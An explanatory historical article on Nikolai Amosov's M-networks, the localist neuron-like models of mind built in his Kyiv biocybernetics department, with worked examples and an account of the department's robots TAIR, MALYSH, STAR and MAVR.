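# Nikolai Amosov's M-networks and neural-network research at the Kyiv Institute of Cybernetics

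## What was Amosov's department trying to build?

M-networks are computer models of the human mind that researchers in Kyiv developed from the 1960s onward. Each node in an M-network stands for a concept, a feeling or an action, and the nodes excite or inhibit one another. Nikolai Amosov (1913–2002), a Soviet and Ukrainian heart surgeon, proposed the idea. He also headed a department of biocybernetics, the field that applies the theory of control and information to living things. He wanted to build a running model of an entire human mind, with motives, feelings and a sense of other people.

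Amosov trained as both an engineer and a doctor. He worked as a shift mechanic at a power station in Arkhangelsk before entering medical school, qualified in medicine in 1939, and earned an engineering diploma by correspondence in 1940. In a recollection in the Amosov National Institute of Cardiovascular Surgery's museum guide, *Меморіальний кабінет-музей академіка М.М. Амосова* (2024), he wrote that he had hoped to study physiology but that the only postgraduate place was in surgery. He pursued that interest in notebooks of hypotheses about how thinking works and how the body's regulating systems interact.

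Sources differ slightly on when Amosov began to lead the department. Some biographies say he headed it from 1959 to 1990, but a centenary article in the Ukrainian Neurosurgical Journal, *Академіку Миколі Михайловичу Амосову — 100 років* (2013), says he founded it in 1960 at the Institute of Cybernetics of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences. According to Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Institute of Cybernetics of the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine*, the institute was not created until 1962, when it succeeded the Academy's Computing Center, which dated from 1957. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov directed the institute until 1982. The dates are consistent if Amosov's department began inside the Computing Center and stayed when the center became the institute.

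Modeling the mind was only part of the department's work. The centenary article also lists studies of how the heart regulates itself, a physiological model of the body's "internal environment", and computer models of the social side of human behavior.

### The Soviet setting

The project would have been politically risky a decade earlier, but by the early 1960s the Soviet state was paying for research of this kind. The CIA's *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (1964) traced rapid growth in the field from 1956 and a national program for cybernetics from 1959. It attributed the state's support to the needs of a planned economy, in which officials hoped for machines that could make decisions when data were incomplete or too numerous for a person to handle. The report rated Soviet work as about level with American work, but it relied chiefly on open Soviet publications, which are more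 reliable evidence of what scientists were free to discuss than of what their machines could do.

The same report describes a conference on the philosophical problems of cybernetics, which drew about 1,000 specialists to Moscow in June 1962. Six of the ten papers were closely related to artificial intelligence. Participants broadly agreed that models could reproduce human intellectual activity, but disagreed more about whether a machine could surpass people. The neurophysiologist Pyotr Anokhin held that a machine can only solve problems that people set, using decision procedures that people put into it. Glushkov and the engineer A. A. Feldbaum replied that existing machines could already pose and solve subsidiary problems of their own while solving a complicated problem. Glushkov thought that an artificial system could reproduce any form of human thought, and that a machine might become "smarter"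 than one person or a group, but never smarter than human society as a whole.

The sharpest dispute was about consciousness. Some speakers argued that we infer consciousness in other people from their behavior, and that the same responses from a machine would justify the same inference. Others tied consciousness to a subjective element that arose from labor and social relations during human evolution. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov defined life and thought by their function, and concluded that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being would itself be a thinking being.

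The CIA analysts used literature available by May 1, 1964, and checked additional material up to July, before Amosov's main book appeared in 1965. Their report is therefore evidence about the climate in which he worked, but not about his model or its reception.

*The "Bible" of the Biocybernetics Department*, the department's own unsigned history, attributes the new freedom partly to a debate over Ivan Pavlov's theory of higher nervous activity. The theory explained behavior as built from conditioned reflexes, and Soviet physiologists had long treated it as doctrine. The history says "A. N. Bernstein" started the debate, evidently meaning Nikolai Bernstein, a physiologist known for his work on movement. According to the history, the traditional Pavlovians suffered a considerable but incomplete defeat, and the official thesis that higher brain functions cannot be reduced to lower ones lost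 some of its force. Meanwhile, psychologists had begun to openly describe mental processes as information processing.

That is an insiders' view of who won. It is easier to confirm that the debate took place. *Translations on Higher Nervous Activity*, from the US government's Joint Publications Research Service, includes articles on the philosophical problems of psychology and brain science from a late 1962 issue of the journal named after Pavlov.

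The department's history describes Soviet scientists' reaction to Amosov's book as "weakly aggressive", but no official rejection followed and the work continued. The history suggests that his seat in the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, helped make his theories ideologically acceptable. The timing makes this possible, since Gooch (2023), in *Nikolai Mikhailovich Amosov*, dates his service as a deputy from 1962.

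### The hypothesis and the books

Amosov formulated his hypothesis about how the human brain processes information in 1964 and published it the next year in *Modeling of Thinking and of the Mind*. According to the department's history, he chose to study the brain of a human being as a social being, rather than memory, perception or learning. The book guided the department's researchers for a couple of decades, which is why the history's title refers to it as the "Bible". In the United States, JPRS issued a translation of a paper by Amosov and colleagues, *One approach to modeling psychological functions, USSR* (1965), in May 1965, and Spartan Books in New York published the book in English as *Modeling of thinking and the mind* (1967).

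Amosov explained his program to a general audience in *Моделирование сложных систем* ("Modeling of Complex Systems", 1968), a booklet with a print run of 20,000. He began by arguing that people remain unhappy because of disease, badly raised children and social conflict, and that all three result from an inability to control complex systems such as the body and the psyche. Control requires knowledge, and for Amosov, knowing anything meant having a model of it in the cerebral cortex.

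Amosov defined a model as a system, with its own structure and function, that reflects the structure and function of an original. A model always simplifies the original and usually distorts it. A photograph reflects structure, and an electrocardiogram reflects one function of the heart. Amosov cared most about models that run, which he called "acting" models. A computer program that contains the parts of a system and their effects on one another can run on its own. A verbal description of a mind needs a reader to imagine it working, and every reader constructs a slightly different mind from it.

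Amosov also argued that a machine could model a mind, and his reasoning was close to Kolmogorov's. He held that the behavior of a complex system depends more on how it processes information than on how it transforms matter and energy, so one could in principle keep the system's program and replace the physical processes that carry it out. He used "program" to mean an ordered sequence of changes, built into a system's structure, that outside influences set off.

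### Why feelings and other people had to be in the model

A model of memory or perception would not have been enough for Amosov, because in the booklet's account people's decisions also depend on their feelings. A person recognizes a situation, and the recognition arouses several feelings. Some come from instincts and others from what society has instilled, such as duty, and they may prompt incompatible actions. The person imagines taking each action and registers how pleasant and how unpleasant the expected feelings are.

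The brain also holds models of other people, usually those closest to the person, and these models include their feelings. The person works through the options again from those people's points of view. Expecting them to be pleased or distressed makes the person feel pleasure or distress too. The person then chooses the action that most excites a center for the pleasant and least excites a center for the unpleasant. Amosov's booklet gives no formula for cases in which one action scores best on pleasure and another scores best on avoiding displeasure, so a programmer would have had to supply one.

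Amosov argued that upbringing, through long training, can make the actions society wants overpower those that the body's needs support, and can suppress the natural feelings that accompany those needs. He thought this capacity of the cortex to override instinct made society possible. If he was right, a simulated mind without feelings or without other people would lack the main causes of human conduct.

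He treated consciousness in the same way, as a set of programs. Attention was its first stage, to which he added the separation of real from imagined events, orientation in time, and the distinction between "I" and "not-I". He described consciousness as information processing but still gave society a large part in it, combining two positions that had been opposed in Moscow in 1962. He also kept some of the older vocabulary, using Pavlov's term "signal systems" in his account of speech.

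### What he expected from machine models

Amosov had high hopes for models that could be run as programs. He thought scientists who study different parts of a system could each write a program for their own part and join the programs together. The joint model might be "smarter" than all of its makers combined, in the sense that it could reveal new phenomena no single researcher would notice, because nobody can run so complicated a model in their head. He expected uses in medicine, economic planning and even the choice between forms of society, with the happiness of citizens as one criterion. In a table of the classes of complex systems, he listed a hypothetical system of machines capable of unlimited self-organization after cells, organisms and societies, but added that this last class might never come about.

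For the nearer future, Amosov proposed an "artificial intellect" that would reproduce the part of the brain's information processing that deals with meaning, as distinct from emotion. It would help scientists cope with a rapidly growing literature. Amosov said it would fall short of a model of a personality because it would lack programs for creativity and will. The goal in the booklet was therefore narrower than the whole social human of the 1964 hypothesis, but was a step toward it.

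Calculating such a model means dividing time into short intervals and working out each element's output at the end of each interval from the influences that reach it. This requires a "characteristic" for each element, a quantitative rule that links its inputs to its outputs. Almost none were available from physiology or psychology, and Amosov thought it would take decades to obtain them by experiment. He also warned that with several thousand elements, the calculations would take so long that the results would lose their value.

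Amosov did not want to wait, so he proposed that specialists use experience and intuition to estimate the missing characteristics, run the model, compare its behavior with that of the original, and correct the estimates. He called this heuristic modeling and described such a model as a modern form of hypothesis. The method made it possible to start work in the 1960s, but if researchers can keep adjusting both the structure and the numbers until the behavior looks right, a good match is weak evidence that the brain works the same way. Amosov himself advised caution about results as long as the characteristics remained rough and the structure reflected its author's subjective approach.

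### The parts of a network

Amosov considered networks "similar to neural ones" the most promising of the available techniques for complex systems. Each neuron-like node has an activity, a number that measures how strongly the node is excited at a given moment. Nodes influence one another through links, and each link has a numerical weight that sets how much one node's activity affects the next. A positive weight raises the receiving node's activity (excitation), and a negative weight lowers it (inhibition).

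Suppose a node for "run away" has a link of weight 0.5 from "wolf" and a link of weight −0.6 from "fence". If "wolf" has activity 0.8 and "fence" has activity 0.5, then in the simplest scheme the input to "run away" is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, compared with 0.4 if "fence" were inactive.

In the booklet, Amosov explained recognition with a still simpler network, in which every node is either on or off. The bottom level, or "storey", consists of receptors. When receptors *a*, *b*, *d* and *f* are on, they switch on two nodes above them: *A*, which responds to *a* and *b*, and *B*, which responds to *d* and *f*. Together, *A* and *B* switch on a single node α on the third storey, and α then represents the whole image. The activity of the nodes serves as short-term memory, and the links between them as long-term memory. A rich scene may switch on many competing nodes at once, so Amosov modelled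 attention as an amplification-inhibition system that strengthens the most active node and suppresses the rest.

Amosov complained that people wrongly called such models neural networks. A node did not have to stand for a nerve cell and could instead stand for an organ, a person or a social group, depending on the model's purpose. In an M-network, a node stands for something that has meaning to the person whose mind is being simulated, which makes M-networks similar to semantic networks. A semantic network is a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links are relations or associations between them, such as a link "eats" from "wolf" to "sheep". Such a graph can be a static record of facts, but an M-network also has activity that spreads along the links and changes from moment to moment.

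The node α is an example of localist representation, in which one node stands for one concept. A localist network with eight nodes can represent eight concepts, such as "wolf" at node 1 and "sheep" at node 2. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. With the same eight units, "wolf" might be the pattern 10100100 and "dog" the pattern 10100010. These patterns share two of their three active units, so their overlap can represent the similarity between wolves and dogs. Eight units with three active at a time allow 56 patterns.

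M-networks were localist, meaning that each node represented one concept. This suited heuristic modeling, because a researcher who knows that a node means "fear" can estimate by hand what should excite it. Every new concept also required another node, and Ernst Kussul, who later succeeded Amosov as head of the department, eventually led his group toward patterns distributed across many nodes.

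## How did an M-network represent knowledge and choose an action?

An M-network stored knowledge in its nodes and links. It chose an action when activity spreading along the links made one action node stronger than the other action nodes. Amosov explained most of this mechanism in his 1968 booklet, which does not yet use the name "M-network" and describes the rules for a node's activity in words. *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks* (Amosov, Kasatkin and colleagues, 1973) then presented the main "psychological programs" as semantic networks. Its abstract lists models of planning, decision making, forming complex concepts and evaluating situations. In the same year, Amosov, Alexander Kasatkin, Lyubov Kasatkina and S. A. Talaev published a book on the approach, which Amosov lists as *Automata and Intelligent Behavior* in *Algorithm of intellect and its evolution* (1979).

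### What a node could stand for

Amosov divided the network into three regions: one for the outside world, one for actions, and one for feelings, which reflect the body's state and needs. Nodes in the first region could stand for events as well as objects. In the booklet's example, a single receptor is either on (1) or off (0) at each tick of a clock. Nodes on the second storey each respond to a particular run of three ticks, and a node on the third storey responds to two such runs in order, such as 101 followed by 110. If an animal has met a sequence often, the first part is enough to excite the node for the whole sequence. The animal can then react to the rest before it happens, which Amosov considered the basis of foresight.

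Recognition was approximate because a node on a high storey responded to many similar patterns below it, and its activity did not show which of them had occurred. The network also needed the lower nodes to keep the details. Amosov added nodes for "qualities" such as the strength and speed of a stimulus, which became active alongside the nodes for meaning. The same spoken sentence, for example, can mean different things depending on its intonation, tempo and loudness.

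No memory could hold a node for every possible scene. Amosov therefore supposed that the eye moves from one part of a scene to the next, and that each part excites a familiar node. Temporary links join these nodes in the order the eye reached them. An animal that sees a wolf, a sheep and a river has no node for that combination, but it can briefly hold the three together and add up its reactions to each. If the situation keeps recurring, a single node for all of it forms on a higher storey.

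### How activity changed from moment to moment

A node's activity depended on the influences reaching it and on its own recent past. Activity outlasted the stimulus for a while and then faded. A simple rule with these properties is:

next activity = *r* × present activity + sum of (link weight × sender's activity) + outside input

Here *r*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its activity that a node keeps from one step to the next. With *r* = 0.5, the activity of a node that receives no input falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.2. The formula is an illustration, not Amosov's own. He expected the real relations to be more complicated, since receptors usually respond nonlinearly and adapt to a continuing stimulus.

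The booklet describes how to run a network once the researcher has chosen such rules. The researcher first holds the outside influences constant and looks for a steady state by guessing a value for every node and checking whether the inputs and outputs balance. If they never do, the diagram or the rules need correcting. The researcher then applies a disturbance and recalculates every node at short intervals, which should be no longer than the elements' response delay because longer ones hide the effects of feedback.

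### How one node became the focus of attention

When a scene excited many nodes, the amplification-inhibition system amplified the most active one and suppressed the rest. A node could become the most active because the stimulus was strong, past training had made it easy to excite, or a feeling supported it. Amosov thought an animal sees everything but mainly recognizes what worries or interests it.

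The suppressed nodes continued to work at a lower level. Amosov used this to explain the subconscious, which he regarded as a way of processing information rather than a place in the brain. Weakly active nodes gather information about secondary matters, and one of them can take over attention if it becomes important enough.

The system selects a node by comparing levels of activity. It has no separate measure of importance, so it selects what matters only if feelings and training have already raised the right node's activity. The selected node then gets a boost, which makes it more likely to be selected again at the next step. If the boost is too small, attention keeps shifting, and if it is too large, attention stays on one thing even when the surroundings change.

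### From recognition to action

Recognition combines many signals into one node, while in action one node excites many. A node on a high storey, such as "go to the river", excites nodes for smaller movements, which finally excite the muscles. The same action may have several versions. In Amosov's scheme, feelings, the qualities of the situation and the readiness of each lower node determine which version starts. Inhibition then blocks the others until it is complete. Signals from the muscles switch the network from one movement to the next and pass upward when the series ends.

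Imagining an action uses the same kinds of nodes as perception. A possible action excites the nodes for its expected results, and these excite feelings. In this design, planning means running part of the network with its connection to the muscles off. Once the action begins, the person compares what happens with the plan. A mismatch can lead to more effort, a change of plan or giving up.

Amosov also warned that a controller that ignores feedback will carry on with a failing plan, while one that reacts too strongly will keep changing plans and achieve nothing. He recommended a middle course and a supply of alternative plans, but gave no rule for deciding how strongly to react.

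### An illustration with four nodes

The following invented example uses the formula above with *r* = 0.5. An animal has nodes for "hunger", "food seen", "danger seen" and "approach". "Hunger" excites "food seen" and "approach", and "food seen" excites "approach", each with a weight of 0.5. "Danger seen" inhibits "approach" with a weight of −1. The body adds 0.2 to "hunger" at every step. Food is in view from step 1 and adds 0.3 to "food seen", and a predator is in view from step 2 and adds 0.7 to "danger seen". After each calculation, the amplification-inhibition system adds 0.1 to the most active node and subtracts 0.1 from the rest, keeping all values between 0 and 1.

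| Step | Hunger | Food seen | Danger seen | Approach | Focus of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none yet |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | food |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 | food |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.05 | danger |

At step 2, "approach" keeps 0.05 of its earlier activity and receives 0.15 from hunger and 0.30 from food, for a total of 0.50 before the system subtracts 0.1. The predator is already in view, but attention stays on the food because "food seen" is at 0.75 before amplification and "danger seen" is at 0.70. At step 3, the danger node has reached 1.00, and its inhibition has reduced "approach" almost to zero.

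If the animal starts to move when "approach" reaches 0.3, it sets off at step 2 and stops at step 3. In a well-fed animal with the same links, hunger stays at zero and "food seen" reaches only 0.50 at step 2 before amplification, so attention goes to the danger at once and the animal never sets off. Hunger changes both what the animal attends to and what it does, although the network has no rule for either effect.

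### How use changed the network

Links carried activity more easily with use and weakened without it. Amosov also supposed that cells in the newer parts of the human cortex become much more active on their own after they have worked. Training could therefore change both links and nodes. It could also add nodes, because a frequently repeated combination acquired a node of its own. In his similar explanation of creativity, a search or an accident brings existing nodes together in a new combination, and links then fix that combination in memory.

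A network can use its knowledge while acquiring more only if its activity changes much faster than its links. Caianiello (1961) separated the two mathematically in *Outline of a Theory of Thought-Processes and Thinking Machines*. His "neuronic equations" have fixed coefficients and determine the network's behavior at each instant, while his "mnemonic equations" determine how the network changes over the long term. This separation assumes that learning is relatively slow. Amosov likewise distinguished memory held in activity from memory held in links, but the similarity does not show that he took the distinction from Caianiello.

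Strengthening links by use can reinforce mistakes. Suppose that each step strengthens a link by a tenth of the product of the activities at its two ends, and that forgetting subtracts 0.01. At step 2 of the example, the link from "food seen" to "approach" gains 0.1 × 0.85 × 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.024, even though approaching was a mistake, because the rule doesn't take into account whether the result was good. In Amosov's account, a completed action leaves a memory that can include the sensations that went with it, so an unpleasant outcome could still count against the action next time. That correction depends on the network recalling the right memory when it evaluates the options.

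The process can also reinforce itself, because strong nodes are active more often and so become stronger. Amosov accepted this as a feature of real minds and used it to explain why people become absorbed in a pursuit and why small early influences can send similar people in different directions. He thought that when feedback is weak, the strengthening can become pathological, distort a person's picture of the present and future, and end in mental illness. A programmer would need to limit the strengthening to prevent the same problem in a simulated mind.

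### How the design compares with other networks

The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958. Its units add up weighted inputs, as an M-network's nodes do, and training changes some of the weights. However, Rosenblatt connected its middle layer to the sensors largely at random and assigned no meanings to the units in that layer. A trainer shows the perceptron examples and corrects its answers, whereas an M-network represents feelings and goals and acts on its own. Amosov probably knew of perceptrons, since Glushkov, the director of his institute, wrote about their theory in the early 1960s, but this does not mean he built on them. Rosenblatt was studying what an initially disorganized network could learn to recognize, while Amosov wanted to see how a mind that already recognizes things would behave.

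Ross Quillian's model of semantic memory, developed in the United States in the mid-1960s, has nodes closer in meaning to those of an M-network. Quillian stored the meanings of words as a graph. To compare two words, his program marked the nodes around each of them, moving outward until the two sets of marks met, then used the path between the words to express how they were related. In 1975, Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus extended this into a theory of spreading activation, in which activity weakens with distance and time, making its dynamics close to an M-network's. But their theory was about how people understand and retrieve words, and it did not include hunger, fear or movement. Amosov formulated his hypothesis in 1964, before Quillian's main publications, so its basic idea is unlikely to have come from them. The department could still have borrowed the term "semantic network", which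 American researchers were using by the time it appeared in the 1973 title.

An M-network most closely resembles the interactive-activation model that James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981 to explain how people read letters within words. The model has a node for each visual feature, letter and word. Compatible nodes excite one another, incompatible ones inhibit one another, and activity decays toward a resting level. McClelland and Rumelhart set the weights by hand, as an M-network's designer did. The main difference in mechanism is that their nodes compete through direct inhibitory links, with no separate system to select a winner. Their model's much narrower scope also made it easier to test than a simulation of an entire person, because they could compare its output directly with detailed measurements of how accurately people identify letters.

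With backpropagation, the designer doesn't have to choose what the units in the middle of a network represent. The method compares the network's output with the correct answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. In 1986, Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams trained a network on the relationships within two family trees. Some of its internal units came to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, although nobody had labeled these features in the training data. The network's inputs and outputs were still localist, with one unit for each person. M-networks had no comparable way to pass an error back through several storeys and correct the links responsible.

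The interactive-activation model and the 1986 work came too late to influence Amosov's original design. His book could have influenced them, since it had been available in English since 1967 from the publisher of Rosenblatt's main book on perceptrons, but that does not show that American researchers used it. The four works Amosov cited in 1979 are all by him or his group, so they are little help in tracing outside influence on the Kyiv work. Unless a more direct connection is found, the best explanation for the similarities is that both groups drew on common ideas about neurons, association and inhibition.

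### How much came from the designer?

The animal in the example avoids the predator because someone gave one link a weight of −1, not because the network learned that predators are dangerous. Renaming the "danger seen" node "node 3" would not change any number in the calculation. Drew McDermott, an American AI researcher, complained in 1976 that programmers in his field often gave parts of their programs names such as "understand" and then credited the programs with those abilities. An M-network is open to the same objection. A node means "danger" only to the extent that real dangers excite it and that it leads to suitable behavior.

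Amosov defended his approach by saying that a modeler should start at the level where the main regularities of a process lie. In the booklet, he argued that a model of cancer has to begin with molecules, because the disease starts in the programs that control how cells multiply. A model of a circulatory disorder can begin with whole organs and ignore their molecules with little loss. If human conduct depends mainly on how concepts, feelings and intentions affect one another, a model of conduct can begin with those and leave out the nerve cells.

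This is a good reason to build such a model, but it assumes the disputed point that concepts are organs of the mind in Amosov's sense. They might instead be products of a finer process that a model must include to get behavior right. Amosov accepted that this can happen, and he wrote that when a model's behavior doesn't match the original and no correction factor fixes it, the modeler has to go down a level. But a designer who is free to adjust hundreds of weights may never be forced to do so.

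The department later used meaningful nodes in VESTA, a program designed for experts to supply the meaning themselves. It helped them express their knowledge as a neural network, which then served as a decision-support system. According to *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, such knowledge is usually vague and hard to formalize.

The learning rules could only partly reduce the designer's role. They could change how strongly "food seen" excites "approach", make a familiar node easier to excite and, in Amosov's theory, add nodes for repeated combinations. They could not replace the receptors or the basic feelings, so the designer still decided what the network could detect and what would be treated as pleasant. Building in basic feelings is easier to defend than making a list of concepts by hand, because animals also begin with innate needs.

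Amosov wrote that in electronic models it was difficult to make elements and links grow stronger with exercise, and extremely difficult to let a network form new links and take in new elements. The department met these problems when it moved from programs to machines. *Active Semantic Networks in Robots with Independant Control* (Amosov, Kasatkin and Kasatkina, 1975) applied the approach to robots. *Transport Robot with Network Control System* (Amosov, 1975) described the inputs and general structure of the network that steered TAIR, a wheeled robot. Each node was a transistor circuit and each link a resistor, so the strength of a link was a property of a physical part. The department concluded from TAIR's trials that it needed networks it could train.

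## What did the simulated agents and robots show?

The department first tried its networks in computer programs and then, from 1972, in vehicles. It reported that the vehicles moved under network control and avoided obstacles. The tests covered much less than Amosov's whole theory, because a vehicle does not need feelings or a model of other people to cross a park.

### Agents inside a computer

The simulations were published in 1973. An article on semantic networks by Amosov and colleagues from that year describes some experimental studies alongside its models. Amosov later cited a book from the same year, *Automata and Intelligent Behavior*, with the subtitle "Experience in Simulation".

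A typical program for a simulated agent also simulates its surroundings. In each interval, the program calculates the activity of every node and carries out the winning action. It then calculates what the agent would sense next and feeds that back into the network. The agent's actions therefore change its later inputs, and an early mistake can lead it into situations the designer never considered. Researchers can also restart the agent from the same position with more hunger or with one link missing, which they cannot do with a person.

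These comparisons matter because sensible behavior alone does not show which parts of a network produce it. The four-node animal described earlier starts toward food at step 2 and stops at step 3, when it reacts to the predator. Without the amplification-inhibition system, "approach" reaches 0.55 at step 2 and falls to 0.15 at step 3, so the animal still starts and stops at the same steps. Its caution is therefore not evidence for that model of attention. Without the link from "danger seen" to "approach", however, "approach" rises to 0.65 at step 3 and the animal keeps walking.

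A simulation also removes most of the work of perception. If the program specifies that a wolf is present, the agent's "wolf" receptor turns on, so the agent never mistakes a bush for a wolf. A robot has to work with whatever its sensors detect.

### From programs to a cart

Kussul started and supervised the robot work. According to the department's history, Amosov at first strongly objected to it as a digression into hardware, but his colleagues reassured him. The history links the change of direction to signs of an approaching crisis in neural cybernetics, which encouraged researchers to look for results with practical value.

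Amosov wrote the 1975 paper on the transport robot with Kussul and V. D. Fomenko, and the one on active semantic networks with Kasatkin and Kasatkina. Kasatkin and Kasatkina also worked on what a robot should know. Kasatkin wrote about representing relations between things and about a robot's model of itself, and Kasatkina wrote about compressing descriptions of scenes. This work was closer to Amosov's original program than the transport robot was.

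The department built the transport robot, TAIR ("Transport Automatic Integral Robot"), between 1972 and 1975. It was a three-wheeled powered cart with a rangefinder and touch sensors. The department was housed at Amosov's heart surgery clinic and tested TAIR in the park nearby. The robot received the coordinates of a point and had to travel there while avoiding people, trees and benches.

### How a network could steer around a tree

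TAIR's network added up its inputs electrically, without a program. The current through a resistor equals the voltage across it divided by the resistance, and currents that meet at a node add together. Halving the resistance therefore doubles the strength of the link. An ordinary resistor cannot supply a negative weight, so an inhibitory link needs a signal of the opposite sign or a separate inhibiting input. All the nodes work at the same time, which avoids the slow calculations Amosov had worried about in 1968.

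This invented example shows how a network can respond to both a destination and an obstacle. A robot faces north, and its destination is 6 meters east and 8 meters north, which is 37 degrees to its right. The activity of "target right" is this angle divided by 90, and it excites "turn right" with a weight of 1. "Obstacle right" has an activity of 1 at contact, falling evenly to 0 at a distance of 5 meters, and it inhibits "turn right" with a weight of −1. "Go straight" has a constant activity of 0.20. The more active of the two action nodes controls the wheels.

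| Situation | Target right | Obstacle right | Turn right | Go straight | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.20 | turn right |
| Tree 2 meters away on the right | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | go straight |
| 3 meters farther north, tree behind | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.20 | turn right |

The robot goes around the tree although its network contains no map or route. In the last row, the pull toward the destination is stronger than before because going straight has increased the angle.

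Such a simple network can also get stuck. If three benches form a U between the robot and its destination, the obstacle nodes turn the robot away from the back of the U and the target node steers it back in. To get out, the robot needs a plan or some memory of where it has been. If an obstacle is directly ahead, small changes in the readings can make the robot swing between left and right without passing on either side. An amplification-inhibition system would help by holding the robot to its first choice for a while. Touch sensors are a last resort for objects that the rangefinder misses.

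### What the TAIR trials established

The department concluded that a fully autonomous robot controlled by a hardware neural network was possible in principle. Its history describes purposeful movement and obstacle avoidance in natural surroundings, but gives no speeds, distances or numbers of collisions, so it supports a claim that the robot worked but not a judgment of how reliable it was. The department also showed a short film about TAIR at the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which dblp's *4th IJCAI 1975* places in Tbilisi on September 3–8, 1975. A film can likewise show that a robot avoided an obstacle once, but not how many attempts it took.

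In their 1975 paper, Amosov, Kussul and Fomenko proposed a control system and a program of further work to investigate and refine it. This is more tentative than the history, which describes the Tbilisi presentation as the successful end of TAIR's development.

The department also claims that TAIR was the first autonomous transport robot in the Soviet Union. Lunokhod 1, which landed on the Moon in 1970, was not autonomous, because a crew on Earth drove it. But the word "transport" matters, because in 1971 the Soviet Union sent two small tethered rovers to Mars that were designed to detect obstacles with bars, back away and go around them without help from Earth. Neither rover operated there.

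Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute in California had already built a mobile robot, later known as Shakey. Nilsson, in *A Mobile Automaton*, described a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, controlled by a separate SDS-940 computer. Shakey also had a rangefinder and touch sensors. Its programs stored information about its surroundings and could plan a series of actions, such as moving between rooms and pushing boxes. TAIR used circuits instead of a programmed computer and worked outdoors, where surfaces and obstacles are much less predictable. However, Shakey was the more direct test of planning, one of the mental functions Amosov wanted to explain.

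### MALYSH and the need for training

TAIR's trials showed the department how complicated it was to organize a robot's interaction with natural surroundings, and that it needed trainable networks. A network of fixed resistors is hard to correct because changing the strength of a link means replacing a resistor. The designer also has to choose every strength before knowing how the sensors will respond to a hedge or a moving person.

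In 1979 the department built a prototype called MALYSH ("little one") to study how far it could go in creating teachable robots with network control. Training could correct a designer's mistake, as a change to the invented example shows. Suppose the designer has made the link from "obstacle right" to "turn right" too weak, at −0.3. Near the tree, "turn right" has an activity of 0.41 − 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.23, which is higher than the 0.20 for "go straight", so the robot turns into the tree. If each collision strengthens the inhibitory link by 0.1, one collision lowers the activity of "turn right" to 0.41 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.17, and the robot goes straight next time.

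The touch sensor signals that an action was a mistake, which strengthening links by use does not do. The mistake is easy to correct here because only one link could have caused it. In a network with several layers, the robot would also have to work out which of many links to change.

In *Description of a moving robot as a neuron-like network* (1982), Goltsev and Kussul reported experiments with a laboratory mock-up. An operator specified the destination, and a navigation system continuously updated the robot's coordinates while a neuron-like network steered it among obstacles. The journal received the article in January 1981, so the mock-up may have been MALYSH, but it could also have been the next prototype, STAR.

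Continuous updating matters because a network can steer well and still arrive in the wrong place. If a robot's estimate of its heading is wrong by 5 degrees, it will be more than 4 meters off course after traveling 50 meters. The experiments also could show less about the network because a person set the goal and a separate system tracked the position.

### Larger loads and rougher ground

In the 1980s the Soviet party and government directly ordered work on robotics, which gave many artificial intelligence researchers a place to work. The department built STAR in 1980–1981 as a prototype for a larger transport robot based on a commercial loader, and used it to develop the control algorithms. A small prototype makes sense because a heavy machine needs more room to stop and can't safely learn by bumping into things.

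For the next project, the Ministry of Defense ordered an autonomous robot that could cross complex, uneven ground. The department tested and refined its algorithms on a prototype called MAVR from 1984 to 1986. MAVR's control circuits sat inside its barrel-shaped wheels for protection. It had rangefinders, touch sensors and optical sensors. A decision-making block used their readings to choose a direction or another action, and separate mechanisms carried out the choice.

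On rough ground, a single rangefinder reading cannot establish whether something is an obstacle, because that depends on the slope, the surface and what the wheels can manage. On a park path, the robot should avoid most things that block the rangefinder. On a hillside, it may be able to climb a bank that blocks the rangefinder, while a ditch that returns no echo could overturn it.

MAVR's network ran on a computer in the vehicle. This made training more practical than on TAIR, because the strength of a link could be a number in memory instead of a physical part. The department says MAVR was highly maneuverable because of its unusual construction, so good performance on rough ground would not by itself show that the network worked well.

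MAVR was the department's last robot. According to the history, Soviet industry could not make effective use of such intelligent devices, and the robotics boom gradually subsided. This is a plausible reason for the work to end, but it comes from the people who had offered the devices, and the customers may have disagreed about whether the robots were ready.

### Did the robots test a theory of the mind?

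The robots tested one part of Amosov's approach, the idea that a network of neuron-like nodes could turn sensor readings into suitable actions quickly enough to control a body. Showing this mattered because a network that works in simulation may fail when its inputs are noisy and its surroundings change while it calculates.

However, steering toward a target while avoiding obstacles doesn't require anything like a human mind. In the late 1940s, the British neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises" that moved toward light and backed away from obstacles. Each had two sensors and two vacuum tubes, which Walter compared to nerve cells. TAIR had a harder task, but its success could not show that its designers had discovered how people think, because far simpler machines already behaved similarly.

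Amosov's theory was mainly about conflicts between feelings and about people's models of one another. TAIR was given its destination, so it did not have to choose a goal. It had to avoid the people it met in the park, as it did trees and benches, but it needed no model of their feelings to do so.

A robot with needs of its own could have tested more of the theory. For example, researchers could have given it a delivery to make while its battery was running low, then checked whether the battery level changed both what it attended to and what it did. To support a theory of the human mind, they would still have needed to show that the robot's behavior matched human behavior, since many designs can make a robot recharge.

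After the trials, the department concluded that it needed trainable networks. This suggests that heuristic modeling, in which researchers estimated and corrected links by hand, was not enough even for moving a cart around a park. The method should be harder to apply to a mind, which has far more links than the cart's network, and nobody can observe most of their effects separately. Kussul's group went on to design networks that depended less on hand-made nodes.

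### VESTA and expert knowledge

The collective book *Neurocomputers and Intelligent Robots* (1991) presented the results of the MAVR research and summed up the department's main work from the 1980s. It also covered methods for building expert systems, which are programs that give advice based on specialists' knowledge. The practical product of this research was VESTA.

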